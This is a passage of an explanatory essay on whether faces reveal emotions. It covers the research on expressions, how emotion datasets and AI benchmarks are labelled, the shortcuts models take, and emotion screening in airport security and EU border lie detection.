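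Barrett and colleagues also cite a review of 21 studies of people born blind. In the better-designed studies, blind and sighted people made similar spontaneous faces, and in both groups the faces matched the predictions weakly or not at all. When they posed, sighted people came closer to the standard faces for negative emotions, which suggests that people learn the standard poses partly by looking at others. A basic emotion theorist can still cite the similar spontaneous faces as evidence, since blind people can't have copied them by sight, although they may have learned something from listening.

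To avoid relying on amateurs' poses, Tuan Le Mau and colleagues studied professional actors in *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* (2021). They used 604 photographs from two books by the photographer Howard Schatz, who had given actors detailed situations to play. In one, a biker comes out of a bar just as a man in a Porsche backs into his Harley. The scenarios contained no emotion words, according to Northeastern University's *You can't determine emotion from someone's facial movements*, so the actors couldn't simply illustrate a word such as "anger".

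The researchers had 839 people rate how strongly the scenarios, without the photographs, evoked each of 13 emotions, and they assigned each scenario to the emotion with the highest rating. Three experts coded the action units in the photographs by hand, because the available software systematically miscoded some of them. The researchers then compared each face with the configuration that basic emotion theorists predict, using a match score:

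m = 2 × (action units in both) ÷ (units in the actor's face + units in the predicted configuration)

The score runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. An actor who did nothing but lower his brows would share one unit with the EMFACS code for anger, which has four, and score 2 × 1 ÷ 5 = 0.4. The researchers counted 0.4 as a moderate match. (They took the median over several published versions of each configuration, so the real score could differ.)

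Even by this fairly forgiving measure, the median match was below 0.4 for nine of the 13 emotions. It was 0.50 for happiness, 0.44 for both fear and surprise, and 0.63 for awe, though only two of the 604 scenarios were about awe. Le Mau and colleagues report that about 30% of the anger portrayals included a scowl, and that about half of all scowls came from scenarios about something other than anger. The scowl still had the best specificity of any face they could test.

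The researchers repeated the analysis with the 444 most intense scenarios, and the predicted faces were no more common. The average share of those faces that appeared with an emotion other than the predicted one rose from 58% to 77%, possibly because intense situations tend to evoke several emotions at once.

The study is limited as evidence about felt emotion, because the actors may not have felt anything. Good actors also avoid clichés, which would make the standard faces rarer in a book of portraits than in life, and still photographs miss how an expression unfolds. But actors are trying to be understood, so one might expect their faces to be clearer than those of people who are angry and not acting. The study is best taken as evidence that skilled actors show anger in many ways and use a scowl for much else.

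### With and without an audience

Field studies avoid the artificial setting but give researchers less control. Barrett and colleagues describe two studies of judo fighters who had just won their matches. The researchers looked for the Duchenne smile, a combination of raised lip corners and raised cheeks that many psychologists have taken as the mark of real enjoyment. In one study, 8 of 55 winners smiled this way, all of them while interacting with someone. In the other, 25 of 119 did. Interacting with an audience predicted the winners' smiles better than their reported happiness did.

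In an earlier study, Olympic medallists likewise smiled on the podium while facing the audience, but not while waiting behind the podium or while turned away from people and towards the flag. Nobody measured how happy they were at each moment, but they probably stayed happy when they turned away. Ekman could explain the solemn faces by a display rule, since many people think one shouldn't grin at a flag, but that explains the wait behind the podium less well. The results fit Fridlund's view that people smile at somebody, although a 2006 study of athletes suggested otherwise, and Barrett and colleagues say that findings from such settings don't replicate well on either side.

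A study that Barrett and colleagues cite found a similar pattern for anger in family life. Videographers filmed families at home over four days, and coders picked out the situations in which a child would be angry, such as quarrels with siblings and refusals from parents. The children raised their voices in 42% of these situations, whined in about 21% and scowled in 16%. A child who wants something may whine because a parent can more easily ignore a scowl.

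Some defenders of emotional expression would accept that a camera without a microphone misses much of the evidence. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in Emotion-Expression Research Outlined in New Report*, Jessica Tracy and her co-authors responded to Barrett's review by proposing that researchers measure the voice, head and body along with the face. That might well produce stronger links between expression and emotion, but a product that took all these measurements would be different from one that scores a photograph.

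Dawel and colleagues (2025) still describe the link between emotions and their predicted expressions as above chance but weak and variable, and say it depends on who is present and how the people know each other.

### Millions of videos

The largest study of whether expressions generalise is by Alan Cowen and colleagues, whose abstract Bownds (2020) reprints in *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide*. They used neural networks to analyse 6 million videos from 144 countries, looking for 16 types of facial expression and the contexts in which each occurred, such as weddings, fireworks and sporting competitions. Each type had its own associations with contexts, and 70% of this pattern was the same across 12 regions of the world.

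This result is hard to explain if people in different cultures move their faces in unrelated ways. But the study links expressions to situations, and nobody asked the people in the videos what they felt. The 16 types of expression come from human raters, English speakers supplied labels such as "awe" and "triumph", and software identified the contexts. The study therefore shows that faces raters would call triumphant appear more often at sports events than elsewhere, and that this pattern is much the same in many countries.

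The 70% describes how much of the pattern of associations the regions share, not the percentage of people at a wedding who make the same face. Even a very weak association could be perfectly preserved in every region. Videos that people choose to film and share may also overrepresent occasions on which everyone's face matched the event.

A 2024 study, *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, comes closer to measuring felt emotion because participants reported what they felt. The researchers collected 45,231 facial reactions to 2,185 evocative videos, largely from people in North America, Europe and Japan. The participants' reports varied along 21 dimensions, and their facial movements predicted at least 12 of them, despite what the abstract calls "massive individual differences in experience". Many movements went with similar experiences in Japan and the other regions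 but differed in intensity.

This is probably the best evidence that faces carry information about far more than six emotions. Constructionists would want to know how much of it holds outside a video-watching task. A company would want to know how often the prediction is right about a particular viewer, since facial movements can predict an experience across 45,000 reactions and still leave a great deal of doubt about any one of them.

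### From a scowl to one person

Suppose that 10% of the applicants in a round of interviews are angry, that 30% of the angry ones scowl, and that 5% of the others scowl too. These inputs are illustrative. The 30% is close to Le Mau's figure for actors, and the other two are invented, because nobody has measured them for job interviews. Bayes' theorem gives the probability that a scowling applicant is angry:

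p(anger | scowl) = p(scowl | anger) × p(anger) ÷ [p(scowl | anger) × p(anger) + p(scowl | no anger) × p(no anger)]

With these inputs, the probability that a scowling applicant is angry is 0.30 × 0.10 ÷ (0.30 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.90), or 40%. In a group of 1,000 applicants, 100 are angry and 30 of those scowl. Of the 900 who aren't angry, 45 scowl. So 45 of the 75 applicants who scowl aren't angry. Another 70 applicants are angry but don't scowl. An applicant who doesn't scowl still has a 7.6% chance of being angry, down from 10%, so the absence of a scowl gives the employer very little information.

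Suppose 30% of angry applicants scowl and 5% of the others do. If 10% of applicants are angry, 40% of those who scowl are angry. If only 2% are angry, then out of 1,000 applicants, 6 angry people and 49 others scowl, and the figure falls to about 11%, although nothing about the face or the software has changed. In both cases, seeing a scowl multiplies the odds of anger by six, because a scowl is six times as common among angry people as among others. Odds of 1 to 9 become 6 to 9, which is 40%, and odds of 1 to 49 become 6 to 49, which is about 11%.

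(In the accepted manuscript of Barrett and colleagues' review, a diagram gets this backwards, defining "positive predictive value", the usual name for p(anger | scowl), as the probability that someone who is angry is scowling.)

The 5% may also be too low, which would make the software look more accurate than it is. In Le Mau's study, 128 of the 604 scenarios were about anger. If actors scowled in 30% of those, that makes about 38 scowls, and if half of all scowls came from other scenarios, there were about 38 among the remaining 476, or 8%. This estimate is rough because the study's rules for counting a scowl were more complicated and actors aren't applicants. With 8% in place of 5%, a scowl would mean anger about 29% of the time when 10% of people are angry, and 7% of the time when 2% are.

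If 10% of job applicants are angry and 30% of those scowl, an employer can be 90% sure that a scowling applicant is angry only if fewer than 4 in 1,000 of the applicants who aren't angry scowl. The real rate is probably higher, because people also scowl when they concentrate, such as when reading a contract.

All of this assumes that the software detects scowls perfectly. According to Barrett and colleagues, automated FACS coding agreed with expert coders about 90% of the time or better when the faces were posed, well lit and seen from the front. In a 2017 competition that used everyday photographs, accuracy was below 83%. Newer programs are presumably more accurate, but the 40% would apply even to a flawless one.

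A weak link can still be highly statistically significant. In the illustrative group, 30% of angry people and 5% of others scowl. Among 1,000 people, the probability of so large a difference arising by chance is far below one in a million. But this result shows only that angry people scowl more often than others, and the employer wants to know whether this woman is angry. More data would make the difference in scowling more certain without making her scowl a better sign of anger.

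The average correlation of 0.30 likewise means that, if anger and scowling both followed bell curves, a person who scowled more than average would be angrier than average about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Witkower and colleagues are right that this correlation is large by the standards of social psychology, which mostly studies small influences on groups of people, but it is small for a test used to judge individuals.

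Filming the applicant for longer wouldn't necessarily help either. Ten scowls would be much stronger evidence than one if each had a separate cause, but if the sun is in her eyes, she will probably keep scowling for the same reason. Comparing her expressions with those she makes in other situations would solve part of the problem, but an interviewer rarely has that footage.

When an expression is only weakly linked to an emotion, it is more useful for comparing averages over many people than for judging one person. If a studio shows two cuts of a comedy to two large audiences and one audience smiles twice as much, that is some evidence that it was more amused, because individual differences in smiling largely cancel out and amusement is the emotion most closely tied to its expression. The comparison still depends on the audiences being alike in other ways, including how many people came with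 friends.

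## What the emotion labels behind AI systems record

To measure how often angry people scowl, a researcher needs some way of knowing who is angry. Engineers who want software to recognise anger have the same problem on a larger scale, and they usually ask other people to label the pictures. Software trained on those labels learns to predict perceived emotion. If it does well on a test labelled the same way, its answers match the labellers' judgements, which may or may not be right about what anyone felt.

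### Poses, search terms and annotators

The simplest way to get labelled faces is to ask people to pose expressions, as researchers did with 123 people for CK+, one of the older collections. The label initially records which expression the researcher requested, so an unconvincing fear face is still labelled "fear" unless somebody checks it.

*AffectNet* (Mollahosseini, Hasani and Mahoor, 2017) reviews these collections and the later ones that replaced poses with pictures from the web. FER-2013 began with Google searches for 184 emotion-related keywords. People then removed the pictures that looked wrong, leaving 35,887 small greyscale faces, so each label is a search term that a person accepted. For EmotioNet, software detected action units in a million pictures, and a rule translated combinations of them into emotion words. A face with action units 1, 2, 12 and 25 (raised brows, raised lip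 corners, parted lips) was labelled "happily surprised". That label records a facial configuration, whether or not anyone would have described the face that way.

Only a few of the reviewed collections include reports from the people on camera. One has 32 people watching music videos, another has 46 people on video calls, and a third has 60 people doing tasks meant to provoke emotions. All three come from laboratories.

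Mollahosseini and his colleagues built AffectNet themselves, and it is much larger and widely used. They combined emotion words with words for gender, age or ethnicity ("furious young lady", "astonished senior"), asked native speakers to write equivalents in five other languages, and ran 1,250 queries through three search engines. Twelve annotators at the University of Denver then labelled about 450,000 of the pictures, assigning each to one of the usual eight categories or marking it "none", "uncertain" or "non-face". The search terms were poor labels. The annotators labelled 12% of the pictures returned by anger queries as angry and 30% as happy.

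The budget allowed one annotator per picture, so most labels are one person's opinion. To see how much this mattered, the team gave 36,000 pictures to a second annotator, who knew neither the search term nor the first answer. The two agreed on 60.7% of them. When one annotator chose happiness, the other did too 80% of the time, compared with 62% for anger. Agreement was lowest for "none", which covers people who look, for example, sleepy, bored, confused or focused. When one annotator chose "none", the other agreed only 10% of the time and chose anger 17% of the time. An applicant frowning at a contract probably belongs in "none", but a classifier that can only output the usual eight emotions would have to give her one of those labels.

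These 36,000 pictures became AffectNet's test set, and each needed a single label. When the annotators disagreed, the label was the emotion in the search query if one of them had picked it, which settled 29.5% of the disagreements. The rest were settled at random. About 28% of the test labels (0.393 × 0.705) are therefore random choices between two opinions, and a model could score 100% only by guessing all of those choices correctly. Even the annotators would match the official labels only about 80% of the time on average, because only one of them can match the label on each disputed picture.

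The annotators also rated each face for valence and arousal. They agreed fairly well on valence (a correlation of 0.82) and less well on arousal (0.57). Their software displayed a warning if the scores fell outside a region set for the chosen emotion. For a "happy" face, that region required an arousal between −0.2 and 0.5. Annotators could override the warning, but the software probably produced some of the close match between emotion words and scores in AffectNet. Expression editors that learn from AffectNet, such as the one in *Facial Expression Editing with Continuous Emotion Labels* (2020), can inherit these limitations.

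### With and without a list of words

How much observers agree also depends on which answers researchers allow. Ekman, Sorenson and Friesen (1969) showed photographs of faces to people in the United States, Brazil, Japan, Borneo and New Guinea, and asked them to choose from a fixed list of emotion words. The textbook chapter *Basic Emotion Theory and Social Constructivist Theory* reproduces the results. The table gives the most common answer in some of the groups and the percentage of people who chose it. The Fore of New Guinea answered partly in Pidgin and partly in their own language.

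| Intended emotion | United States | Japan | Fore, in Pidgin | Fore, in Fore | Sadong, Borneo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 97 | 87 | 99 | 82 | 92 |
| Anger | 69 | 63 | 56 | 50 | 64 |
| Fear | 88 | 71 | 46 | 54 | 40 |
| Sadness | 73 | 74 | 55 | 56 chose anger | 52 |
| Surprise | 91 | 87 | 38 | 45 chose fear | 36 |
| Disgust or contempt | 82 | 82 | 29 | 44 | 26 chose sadness |

Guessing among six options would give about 17%, and most of the numbers are well above that. Ekman and his colleagues concluded that people everywhere associate the same facial movements with the same emotions. But apart from happiness, agreement was lower in the two societies without writing, though it was still fairly high for anger in Borneo. In three cases, the most common answer in these societies was wrong.

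The psychologist James Russell went through this research in *Is there universal recognition of emotion from facial expression?* (1994) and questioned its methods, including these three:

- Observers had to choose from a list. Someone who sees frustration, or a warning to back off, picks the nearest word available, and many people can converge on a word that none of them would have volunteered.
- The same observer judged all the pictures, and so could compare them or work by elimination.
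- The researchers had selected the photographs beforehand, from poses. Such pictures may be much easier to label than the faces people meet in the street.

Ekman rejected the criticism. Ekman (1993) had already cited Carroll Izard's 1971 finding that people across cultures still agreed on most emotions when they chose their own words. This answers the complaint about lists well, at least for people who have seen many of the same pictures and films. It leaves open how people with little contact with the West would label faces without a list.

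Gendron, Roberson and colleagues (2014), in *Perceptions of Emotion From Facial Expressions Are Not Culturally Universal*, counted only six published experiments that had compared Western observers with people from remote societies. The four that asked people to match faces to words or short stories produced strong evidence for universality, but the two that let people label faces freely did not.

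In one study, Gendron's team had people sort photographs of faces by emotion, either with or without emotion words as a guide. They tested 68 visitors to the Boston Museum of Science and 65 Himba, semi-nomadic herders in northwestern Namibia. Everyone received 36 photographs, which showed six African American men and women each posing anger, fear, sadness, disgust, happiness and a neutral face. Half the participants sorted the photographs into as many piles as they liked, so that everyone in a pile felt the same. The other half did this after hearing the six emotion words in their own language, and were reminded of the words regularly.

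Without the words, the Americans made separate piles for smiling, scowling, wide-eyed and neutral faces, but mixed the sad and disgusted ones. The Himba made separate piles for smiling and wide-eyed faces, but mixed the scowls, pouts and wrinkled noses. To name their piles, the Americans used 4.5 emotion words each on average, while the Himba used 0.8 and preferred to describe actions, such as laughing or looking at something.

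When they heard the words, the Americans sorted the faces neatly into six groups. The Himba's piles changed less, and only the smiling and wide-eyed faces formed clear groups. The team also scored how consistently people kept faces from one category together. The Americans scored 67% and the Himba 50%. Hearing the words raised this score by about four points across both groups, which just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

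The difference between the two cultures is therefore better established than the effect of the words. Sorting cards is an odd task for a herder, and the team excluded 11 of the Himba, some of whom couldn't do it or didn't finish. A basic emotion theorist could also interpret the smiling and wide-eyed piles as two universal emotions, but Gendron and colleagues, who include Barrett, think the Himba may only have noticed that some faces were pleasant and others agitated.

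Other small societies have given similar results. *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers* reports little evidence of universal perception across two studies in Tanzania, and Russell (2017), in *Emotion recognition*, says the same of recent work in Papua New Guinea and Mozambique. By contrast, *Deep learning reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures* found expressions for 12 emotion concepts, including anger, fear and boredom, that people in all six countries studied interpreted alike. Both results can be true, since people in six countries may share meanings that people in a Himba village don't. Still, the six-country study found more agreement than Gendron's work would suggest.

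For someone building a classifier, who labelled the faces matters more than who is right about universality. Twelve people in Denver whose software offers them eight emotions will describe the world's faces in terms of those eight. The classifier then applies their list to everyone on camera, including people who would describe a face by what the person is doing, such as "he's looking at something", rather than by an emotion.

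### Bodies, voices and situations

Annotators usually see little besides the face, which may be why they disagree so much. In *Body cues, not facial expressions, discriminate between intense positive and negative emotions* (2012), Hillel Aviezer, Yaacov Trope and Alexander Todorov tested what happens when people see more. They used photographs of people at moments of intense emotion, including, according to UNSW (2012), professional tennis players who had just won or lost an important point. The right answer therefore didn't depend on anyone's reading of the face.

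Princeton University's *Don't read my lips!* (2013) describes experiments in which one group of 15 people saw only the faces, another saw only the bodies and a third saw both. Those who saw only faces did no better than chance, while those who saw bodies, with or without faces, did far better. Yet 53% of the people who saw both said they had relied on the face.

The team then spliced winners' faces onto losers' bodies, and losers' faces onto winners' bodies. People mostly judged the emotion by the body, so a winner's face on a loser's body looked like the face of someone who had lost. When people rated the faces alone, they judged winners' faces negative more often than losers' faces.

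The main finding seems solid. FORRT's page of the same title, part of an online atlas of replications, records a successful repeat in 2018 and a mixed one in 2026, which again found that people judged pleasantness from the body. But the finding concerns intense expressions, which Todorov compares to a stereo turned up until the sound distorts. A mild smile in an office may be easier to read than the face of someone who has just won a match point. Athletes also tend to make conventional gestures, such as a raised fist, which office workers seldom make after a good meeting.

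Software that analyses the whole scene would probably judge emotions more accurately, but part of the improvement would come from the setting rather than from reading people. A program can use the scoreboard to guess which players are happy without analysing their faces or bodies. Annotators also tend to label brides in wedding photographs as happy, so a model can score well by learning to recognise weddings, and will then label a miserable bride as happy.

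A system that also uses the voice is still trained to predict annotators' ratings. In a collection called RECOLA, which Mollahosseini and colleagues describe, 23 pairs of people worked on a task by video call while researchers recorded their voices, faces, heartbeats and skin responses. The winner of a 2015 contest used all four signals, and its scores correlated with the ratings of six annotators at 0.62 for valence and 0.75 for arousal. The participants described their own state only before and after the task, so a system had no moment-by-moment reports of feeling to learn from.

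More signals would help systems recognize felt emotion if the labels came from the people being recorded, in situations like the ones where the system will operate. Such labels are expensive to collect and bring back the difficulties with self-report, but without them the extra microphones and sensors mostly make the software better at predicting how onlookers would label the emotion.

### Four experts and forty emotions

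In *EmoNet-Face*, Schuhmann, Kaczmarczyk and colleagues (2025) tried to improve on labeling with eight categories and one annotator. They used GPT-4 to extract emotion nouns from a 946-page handbook, and worked with psychologists to reduce 170 terms to 40 categories, from elation and anger to sourness and intoxication. They made the portraits with image generators instead of using photographs. One prompt asked for a close-up of a woman of 70 "who seems to experience triumph". They hired 13 people with psychology degrees through Upwork, a website for freelancers. For the test set, EmoNet-Face-HQ, four of them rated each of 2,500 portraits on all 40 categories, from 0 (absent) to 7.

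The generated faces avoid privacy problems and let the team balance age, sex and ethnicity. Because the people pictured don't exist, the labels can record only perceived emotion. The claim that the woman in the portrait is triumphant is neither right nor wrong, and a model can only match the experts' judgments.

The experts didn't see the same things. Given one portrait, they rated relief at 7, 0, 0 and 3. To summarise such disagreement across thousands of ratings, researchers need a measure that isn't fooled by rare categories. Suppose two experts each see anger in 10 of 100 portraits. If they picked those 10 at random, they would still agree on about 82 portraits, mostly that there was no anger. Cohen's kappa subtracts this:

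κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

κ is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, which here is 0.82. If the two experts see anger in the same five portraits, and each also sees it in five that the other does not, they agree on 90 of the 100 portraits, and κ = (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.44. If only two of their ten angry portraits overlap, they still agree on 84, but κ is 0.11.

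On a scale from 0 to 7, it also matters how far apart two ratings are. Quadratic-weighted kappa squares the difference, so ratings of 4 and 5 cost 1 point while ratings of 0 and 7 cost 49:

κ<sub>w</sub> = 1 − (average squared difference between the two raters) ÷ (average squared difference if their ratings were paired at random)

Agreement between two experts across all 40 categories had a κ<sub>w</sub> of 0.202. Schuhmann and colleagues call this moderate, though researchers usually reserve the term for values above 0.4. On interest, the experts agreed slightly less than chance would predict. Schuhmann and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to ambiguous pictures rather than careless raters. This is plausible, since the list includes concentration, contemplation and interest as separate categories. They also cropped out backgrounds because surroundings change how people read a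 face. If Aviezer's team is right, cropping removes evidence as well as distraction.

Schuhmann and colleagues tested vision-language models and reported that, on average, they were not reliably better than random guessing. Their own specially trained model did about as well as a human expert.

*Parsed Text Understates Vision-Language Models* (Hallmen, Deuser and colleagues, 2026) re-measured the benchmark and found that much of the models' failure came from how they were prompted. The standard prompt required ratings for exactly 25 emotions per face. The experts named about eight on average, so a model that detected three had to make up 22. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored −0.001 with this prompt and 0.432 on the same pictures with another of the benchmark's prompts, which did not have this requirement.

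Hallmen's team kept the pictures, the expert ratings and the use of κ<sub>w</sub>, and changed how they put the question and read the answer. They took eleven freely downloadable models and asked each one, for every portrait and every category, "Does this face express anger?" and so on. They ignored what the model would have written and looked at the probabilities it gave to "yes" and "no" as the first word of its answer. The score was the share of "yes":

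P(yes) = p("yes") ÷ [p("yes") + p("no")]

They converted the probabilities to ratings from 0 to 7 by rank. If the experts gave anger a 7 in 1% of their ratings, the 1% of portraits with the highest P(yes) for anger get a 7, and so on down the scale. They worked out the conversion on half of the portraits and applied it to the other half, so that no portrait's own ratings affected its score.

The researchers focused on the five categories where the experts agreed most: elation, amusement, anger, surprise and gratitude. They chose these before scoring any model. The table shows κ<sub>w</sub> against individual experts for these five categories.

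| What the experts' ratings are compared with | κ<sub>w</sub> |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, told to name 25 emotions | −0.001 |
| Random guessing | 0.008 |
| Eleven models, from their written answers (average) | 0.425 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, without the demand for 25 | 0.432 |
| Another expert | 0.468 |
| Eleven models, from the probability of "yes" (average) | 0.553 |
| The benchmark's specially trained model (smaller version) | 0.555 |
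| The average of three other experts | 0.563 |

All eleven models agreed with an individual expert better than a second expert did, but only one was significantly better than the average of three experts. About half of the gain came from asking about one category at a time, and the other half from reading a probability instead of a printed answer.

The result is less secure than the table suggests. The conversion fits the models' ratings to the way the experts use the scale, and without it the gain shrinks from 0.128 to 0.021, with only two models clearly ahead of the experts. The conversion doesn't explain the whole gain, though, because applying it to one expert's ratings raises expert agreement only to 0.476. On anger alone, the models averaged 0.458, slightly below the experts. When the team tried the method on 2,052 photographs of real people posing six expressions, the method improved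 accuracy by three percentage points on average, but slightly reduced it once they left out the neutral faces.

Software can agree with experts better than experts agree with one another by being closer to the average observer. Suppose each expert's rating combines a shared impression with some personal quirks, and two experts' ratings correlate at r. The shared impression alone would then correlate with any one expert's ratings at √r, which is 0.68 if r is 0.468. (Weighted kappa behaves much like a correlation when the raters use the scale in the same way.) Averaging three experts' ratings removes some of the quirks, so under the same assumptions the average should correlate with a fourth expert's ratings at √3 × r ÷ √(1 + 2r), or 0.58. Hallmen and colleagues measured 0.563. Under these assumptions, a model has room to improve until its agreement with a single expert reaches 0.68.

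An advertiser who wants to know how viewers will read an actor's face could reasonably prefer such a model to one hired psychologist. But an employer can't use it to learn what an applicant feels, and Hallmen and colleagues acknowledge this limit of the ratings. In Aviezer's study of tennis players, observers who saw only the faces couldn't tell winners from losers, and their judgements leaned the wrong way. A model that reproduced those judgements perfectly would have a κ<sub>w</sub> of 1 and would also be unable to tell who had won.

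### Shortcuts

Models can also agree with observers for reasons that have little to do with the expression. In *Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?*, Agarwal, Tsaftaris and colleagues (2026) tested models on short video clips from two collections, with equal numbers from every category. With 11 categories, Gemini 2.5 Flash named the labelled emotion in 39% of clips and a specialist classifier did so in 44%, where guessing would give 9%. With seven categories, Gemini scored 63% and the specialist 62%, where guessing would give 14%. Several other general models did much worse. Agarwal and colleagues describe the general models as lagging behind, although the specialist beat Gemini only on the longer list.

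The general models did badly on emotions that people write about less. Gemini's F1 score, which combines the share of a category's cases that a model finds with the share of its labels for that category that are correct, was 0.60 for happiness, 0.26 for disappointment and 0.09 for helplessness. The models often labeled disappointed people as sad but rarely labeled sad people as disappointed. Similarity between the two faces alone would probably cause mistakes in both directions.

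Agarwal and colleagues compared these scores with how often each emotion word appears in Google's collection of books, as a stand-in for the unpublished training data. The correlation was 0.79 for Gemini and 0.80 for another model, Qwen2.5-VL. Both correlations rest on only 11 categories, and rare words may simply name subtler states. Specialist classifiers, which learn from labelled clips rather than books, had the same weakness. One scored 0.70 for happiness and 0.18 for contempt. But when the team trained two specialists and Qwen2.5-VL on about 1,500 more clips, with equal numbers of each emotion, the models' predictions became more even. This suggests that the mix of training examples matters a good deal.

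The team also shuffled the frames of each clip. The specialist models' F1 scores fell by 15% to 16%, while Gemini's went from 0.376 to 0.363 on the 11-category test and Qwen2.5-VL's rose slightly. These general models seem to treat a video as an unordered set of images. If so, they would barely distinguish a scowl that turns into a smile from a smile that turns into a scowl.

Models seem to use visible teeth as one shortcut when labelling still photographs. For *Reading Smiles*, a person marked whether teeth were visible in 3,500 AffectNet images, 500 for each of seven categories. The researchers then measured each model's average recall, the share of images it labelled correctly in each category, averaged over the seven. GPT-4o scored 0.56 when teeth were visible and 0.45 when they weren't. (An appendix lists the model as GPT-4o-mini.) A classifier built for facial expressions also dropped,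 from 0.46 to 0.39.

This doesn't prove that the models rely on teeth, because a happy face with a closed mouth may be harder for everybody to read, and the researchers didn't edit teeth in or out of the same photograph. The model's mistakes are better evidence. The prompt had also asked whether teeth were visible, and when the model reported teeth that weren't there, its average recall fell to 0.33 and it labeled most faces "happiness", including every surprised face in that group.

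Visible teeth are a poor sign of happiness in these images. Teeth showed in 378 of the 500 happy faces, but also in 329 of the frightened ones and 309 of the disgusted ones. Of the 1,744 faces with visible teeth, only 22% were labeled "happiness", compared with 14% of all the images.

*Reading Smiles* cites experiments in which people, too, rated smiles as more pleasant and more intense when the teeth showed. If AffectNet's annotators were influenced in the same way, the labels contain some of the bias, and a model scores higher for reproducing it. Testing against those labels can reveal a model's bias only if the model relies on teeth more than the annotators did.

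## Emotion scores in policing and hiring

An employer can't decide whether to hire an applicant just from knowing that most observers would call her face angry. Police officers and border guards have the same problem, because they care about fear or anger mainly as a clue to what someone has done or is about to do. Judging intent, honesty or fitness for a job from an emotion label requires separate evidence, and several organisations have made such judgements without it.

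### Construct validity and predictive validity

Psychologists distinguish a test score's construct validity, which is whether it measures what it is named after, from its predictive validity, which is whether it forecasts something else, such as how well a new employee will do the job. A score can have either without the other. A program might measure anger perfectly and be useless for choosing accountants. Another might predict sales because it detected which applicants owned a good webcam, but calling its output "enthusiasm" would still be wrong.

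To test whether an "anger" score has construct validity in job interviews, researchers would film real interviews and gather evidence of anger that doesn't come from the face, such as what applicants report immediately afterwards. High scores should go with reported anger more closely than with concentration, short sight or dim lighting. Applicants have good reason not to admit that the interviewer annoyed them, so the researchers would have to keep the answers from the employer. For a "deception" score, investigators can sometimes find out whether a statement was false, though they can't verify a feeling this way. But this evidence covers only the liars who get caught, and skilled liars may behave differently.

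To check whether emotion scores predict job performance, an employer would score every applicant, hire without looking at the scores, and compare them with the new staff's performance a year later. If the employer hired only high scorers, it couldn't find out how low scorers would have performed. The managers who rate the new staff mustn't see the scores either, because the scores might influence their ratings. A police force could run a similar test at a checkpoint by scoring everyone, searching the people the software flagged along with a random sample of travellers, and not telling the searching officers which were which.

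Each step in the inference from face to emotion to behavior weakens the prediction. The average correlation between people's emotions and their predicted expressions is about 0.30. Suppose that being angry in an interview correlates at 0.20 with being difficult to work with over the following year, an invented and probably generous figure. If scowling is related to being difficult only through anger, the two correlate at 0.30 × 0.20, or 0.06. An applicant who scowls more than average would turn out more difficult than average about 52% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The real link could be stronger if scowling also reflected something lasting, such as a bad temper, but detecting that would require a study of whether scowling predicts later behavior.

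### Behaviour detection at American airports

From 2007, the US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) ran a large trial of emotion screening that used people instead of software. It stationed officers at airports to watch passengers for signs of stress, fear or deception, and to refer suspicious ones for extra screening. The programme, called Screening of Passengers by Observation Techniques (SPOT), had cost about $900 million by 2013.

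That year the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reviewed the evidence in *Aviation Security* (2013). The report cites four meta-analyses, covering more than 400 studies, which found that people detect deception from behaviour at chance or slightly better. GAO interviewed 25 behaviour detection officers, and 21 said that some of the signs were subjective. The auditors also found that officers referred passengers at significantly different rates at different airports. Differences among passengers could explain this variation, but so could officers applying the same signs differently.

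In 2011 TSA's parent department published a study that tried to validate the programme. It compared passengers picked out by officers with passengers selected at random, and found that the officers' choices more often led to a high-risk outcome, such as a fraudulent document. The design was sensible but the department carried it out badly. Officers knew which passengers were random selections, so they may have looked harder at the ones they already suspected. The department also began collecting data at 24 airports, added one after three months and 18 others more than seven months later, although the mix of passengers changes over the year. Even a well-run study of this kind would not have shown that officers could spot attackers, because most people with forged papers aren't planning to attack an aeroplane.

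The department disputed the findings. In 2015 Congress withheld $25 million from TSA until it reported on its evidence, and TSA later cut its list of signs from 94 to 36. It then sent GAO 178 sources to support the new list. GAO found that 175 contained no valid evidence for any specific sign, and that the other three supported eight of the 36. TSA ended the programme in 2017 and moved about 2,660 staff into ordinary screening, though its officials said GAO's advice was only one of several reasons.

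This shows that after ten years, trained officers couldn't demonstrate an ability to detect deception from faces and gestures. It doesn't prove that faces and gestures carry no trace of deception. Software might succeed where people didn't, because it can track dozens of small movements at once and doesn't get tired.

### A lie detector for European borders

The makers of AVATAR, an automated lie detector that relies on eye tracking, tested it on the southern US border. In 2012 they also tried an early version with border guards from several EU countries. Little is known about the results.

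Much more is public about iBorderCtrl, an EU-funded research project to speed up crossings at the EU's land borders. *Intelligent Deception Detection through Machine Based Interviewing* (O'Shea, Crockett and colleagues, 2018) describes its lie detector. Before setting off, a traveller would sit at a webcam and answer questions from an animated border guard. Neural networks would find the traveller's head and eyes in each frame and detect small changes, such as the left eye going from open to half closed. The program tracks 38 such channels and scores each second of video from −1 (truthful) to +1 (deceptive). It then averages the scores over an answer and classifies the answer as truthful at −0.05 or below, deceptive at +0.05 or above, and unknown in between.

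The program never names an emotion. Its developers assume that liars are stressed, think harder, try to control themselves or enjoy the deception, but the network learns directly from examples which movements go with lying. They see this as an advantage because the system doesn't depend on psychologists being right about any particular gesture. They also say that research on microexpressions, the very brief expressions that Ekman trains people to spot, isn't persuasive evidence for using them at borders. Learning from examples is a better design than scoring a traveller's fear and treating it as a sign of guilt, but it makes the system depend entirely on those examples.

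The examples came from 32 volunteers who packed a suitcase. Fifteen kept their own identities and answered truthfully. The other 17 received a false identity and an invented relative, and an accomplice of the experimenters hid a forbidden item in a perfume box. Depending on the group, the item was soap powder representing drugs, a test tube representing a biohazard, or seeds. All the volunteers then answered 13 questions asked by a synthetic voice, while a still picture of a uniformed man was shown.

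When the developers trained the network on some seconds of each volunteer's interview and tested it on other seconds, it was right about 97% of the time. When they tested it on people it had never seen, which is the relevant test for use at a border, accuracy fell to 76% for truthful people and 74% for liars. The network had presumably learned in part to recognise the volunteers, and O'Shea and colleagues accept that the first method builds some of each person's characteristics into the model.

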